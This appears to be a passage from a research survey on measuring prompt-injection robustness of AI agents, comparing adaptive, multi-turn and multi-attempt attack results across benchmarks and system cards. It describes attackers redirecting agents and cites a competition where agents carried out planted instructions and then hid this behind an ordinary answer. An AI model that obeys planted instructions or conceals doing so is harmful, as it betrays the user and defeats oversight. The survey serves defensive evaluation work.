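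Some of these tests used AgentDojo, so the agent and its tasks stayed much the same while the search for attacks improved. Against two defences that work by changing the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1 percent with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95 percent. Against a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2 to 96 percent.

In one method, used on several of the other defences, an attacking model got five tries in each of 32 sessions for every test case and learned from one session to the next. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants in a competition collectively succeeded on every case.

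*IterInject* (2026) suggests that a few rounds of improvement may be enough. It ran an adaptive attack on four models, with 248 cases for each, and succeeded in 635 of the 992 cases. Only 19 of these successes are credited to the starting text alone, and the first success came on about the third try on average. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 229 of 237 successes reportedly needed more than the starting text, which would make the average at least 1.97 tries, but the paper gives 1.62. One of these figures must be wrong or use a different definition. The results for GLM-5.1 are more consistent, with 85 of 86 successes coming after the first try and an average of 6.2 tries.

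These attackers adapt between runs. A study by Cisco, which sells security products, let the attacker adapt within a conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) and SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* give the results for 15 models:

| Model | Single message | Several messages |
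|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 does slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 against single messages but clearly worse against several. Nova Micro has by far the highest rate in the first column but not in the second. Since an attacker who may send several messages can also stop after one, the two tests must have used different requests or missed stronger attacks. The attacker was also the user, so the study shows little about text planted in a file, which can't react to the agent.

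The tests so far combine the three limits in different ways:

| Test | Planted in one run | Attacker adapts | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Same text in every relevant slot | No | 1, or the best of 4 |
| Zou and colleagues, competition | Planted text, typed messages or both | Within and between runs | As many as participants liked |
| Zou and colleagues, ART | Stored attacks | No | 1, 10 or 100 |
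| Nasr and colleagues, agent tests | Text in AgentDojo's slots | Between runs | Many |
| Dziemian and colleagues | One item | Between runs | Many, reported as a rate per attempt |
| Cisco | Nothing, the user types the attack | Within the run | One conversation at a time |

### Success after 1, 15 or 100 attempts

AI developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Several of Anthropic's cards give the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a certain number of attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the formula for the 20 tool calls would predict the later figures from the first:

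| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

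The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the last two rows from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The predictions are simple arithmetic and do not appear in any of these sources.

All the predictions are too high, especially for many attempts, probably because scenarios differ. In some, an attack succeeds within a few attempts, while in others attacks hardly ever succeed, so further attempts mostly repeat successes or failures the tester has already seen. The success rate within 100 attempts therefore mainly measures what share of scenarios have a weakness that the search can find. The rate for one attempt is closer to what a stranger with a single try would achieve.

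The kind of task can matter more than the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when it operated a screen, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards.

Different tests can also reverse the order of models from the same developer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results for indirect prompt-injection attacks on the three versions of GPT-5.6. The average attack success rates were 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna, which makes Sol the weakest of the three by this measure. On the benchmark that Anthropic used for Opus 5, attackers beat Sol within 15 attempts 20 percent of the time, and Schneier on Security describes the other two as less robust than Sol. The attacks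 and tasks also differed, so the number of attempts may not be the cause of the reversal.

That newer benchmark covers 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks. TechFeed reports that it replaced ART because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score there. On ART, 0.1 percent of single attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview, and the success rate stayed near zero with 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the model's system card. So the 2025 finding that ten attempts break nearly every agent no longer holds for the strongest models on ART's stored attacks. It's less clear how these models would do against new attacks, since the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong against a fixed list.

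The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, this result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, if an agent read 20 planted pages in one run and the pages acted independently, at least one attack would succeed in over a third of runs.

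In a comparison from around May 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave results for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection results. Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark.

### The missing experiment

None of these figures measures the effect of planting more items in the same run. Fifteen attempts in separate runs are a poor substitute for 15 items in one run, because the agent starts afresh on every attempt but remembers earlier items within a run. No published experiment appears to vary only the number of planted items.

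The closest study is *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), which varies which tool call contains a single planted instruction. It uses 20 scenarios and counts an attack as successful if the attacker's target appears in a later action. This gives a separate success rate for each position in the run, which an attacker with only one instruction to plant could use to decide where to put it. As with the timed attacks on game-playing agents, a test that always attacks at the same moment can miss the one when the agent is most vulnerable.

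With 20 scenarios, however, each successful attack adds 5 percentage points to the measured success rate. The test could reveal a position where attacks succeed half the time, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a 2 percent rate from a 5 percent rate.

More developers now test single planted instructions at chosen points in a run. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent runs, each from the point where the planted text enters. Gray Swan's attacking program, Shade, had to make the model reach a goal within one turn. The report advises caution in comparing models, because replaying a run on a different model can cause unexpected behaviour and because Shade had been trained against Claude models.

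A tester could run the missing experiment in AgentDojo fairly easily by filling one slot, then two, then five, while keeping the tasks and the text the same. To find the worst case for each number of slots, she would also have to search for the most harmful ones to fill, since choosing them at random would hide weaknesses like Agent B's.

### Which attacker has which budget

A budget of one item suits a stranger who sends one email or writes one product review. This budget is also the easiest to test and to compare across agents. But the same person could easily post fifty reviews, and an agent could read text from several unrelated attackers in one run. The attacker may not know when the agent will read her item, but a cautious tester should still try every position and report the worst result, because an attacker who uses the same product can learn at which positions the agent is weak.

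Planting an instruction at every call suits tests where the attacker has taken over something the agent uses throughout, such as a tool server. The main objection is that few attackers control everything an agent reads. An attacker who did could often cause harm without redirecting the agent, for example by returning false data. This budget also penalises long tasks, as it did with Route B, even if most of their calls go to sources that no outsider can change.

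A limit on the number of sources is often more realistic. Suppose Agent A makes 12 of its 20 calls to a code repository, 5 to one website and 3 to the user's mailbox. An attacker who controls one of these can plant text in every result from it. Mannor and colleagues' committed adversary had the same kind of budget, because a state it spoiled could do harm on every visit. If the agent's calls are independent, an attack succeeds about 22 percent of the time through the repository, 10 percent through the website and 6 percent through the mailbox. Results from one source are probably not independent, so the tester should measure these rates directly.

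Whether the attacker can adapt during the run also depends on the source. The author of a web page usually has to write it before the agent arrives, so a committed adversary is a good model. Someone who runs a tool server sees each request and can change the next reply. Testing every agent against this adaptive attacker would be safe but could make a simple email assistant look worse than it is.

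The number of attempts is harder to match, because attackers can practise. Nasr and colleagues argue that testers shouldn't restrict the attacker's computing power, since the aim is to learn whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. An attacker can rent the same agent, try hundreds of texts in private and then use the best one once. Her private attempts are then the ones that count, and a published attack success rate for a single untested text would greatly understate the risk.

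But an attack practiced on the attacker's copy may not work as well on the victim. In AgentDojo, an attack succeeded 23 percent of the time when it used the wrong name for the user and 46 percent when it used no name. The victim's files and tasks may differ from the copy in many other ways. However, Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

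Real incidents are of little help in choosing between these budgets. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, which ranks software security risks, still puts prompt injection first for language-model applications, although few incidents are known. That might be because few attackers try, or because victims don't notice, as in the competition where agents carried out the attack and then gave the user an ordinary answer.

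When an attacker sends the same email to thousands of people, the success rate for a single attempt is the relevant figure, even if it is low. If 10,000 agents each read the email once and 0.2 percent follow the planted instruction, the attack succeeds about 20 times.
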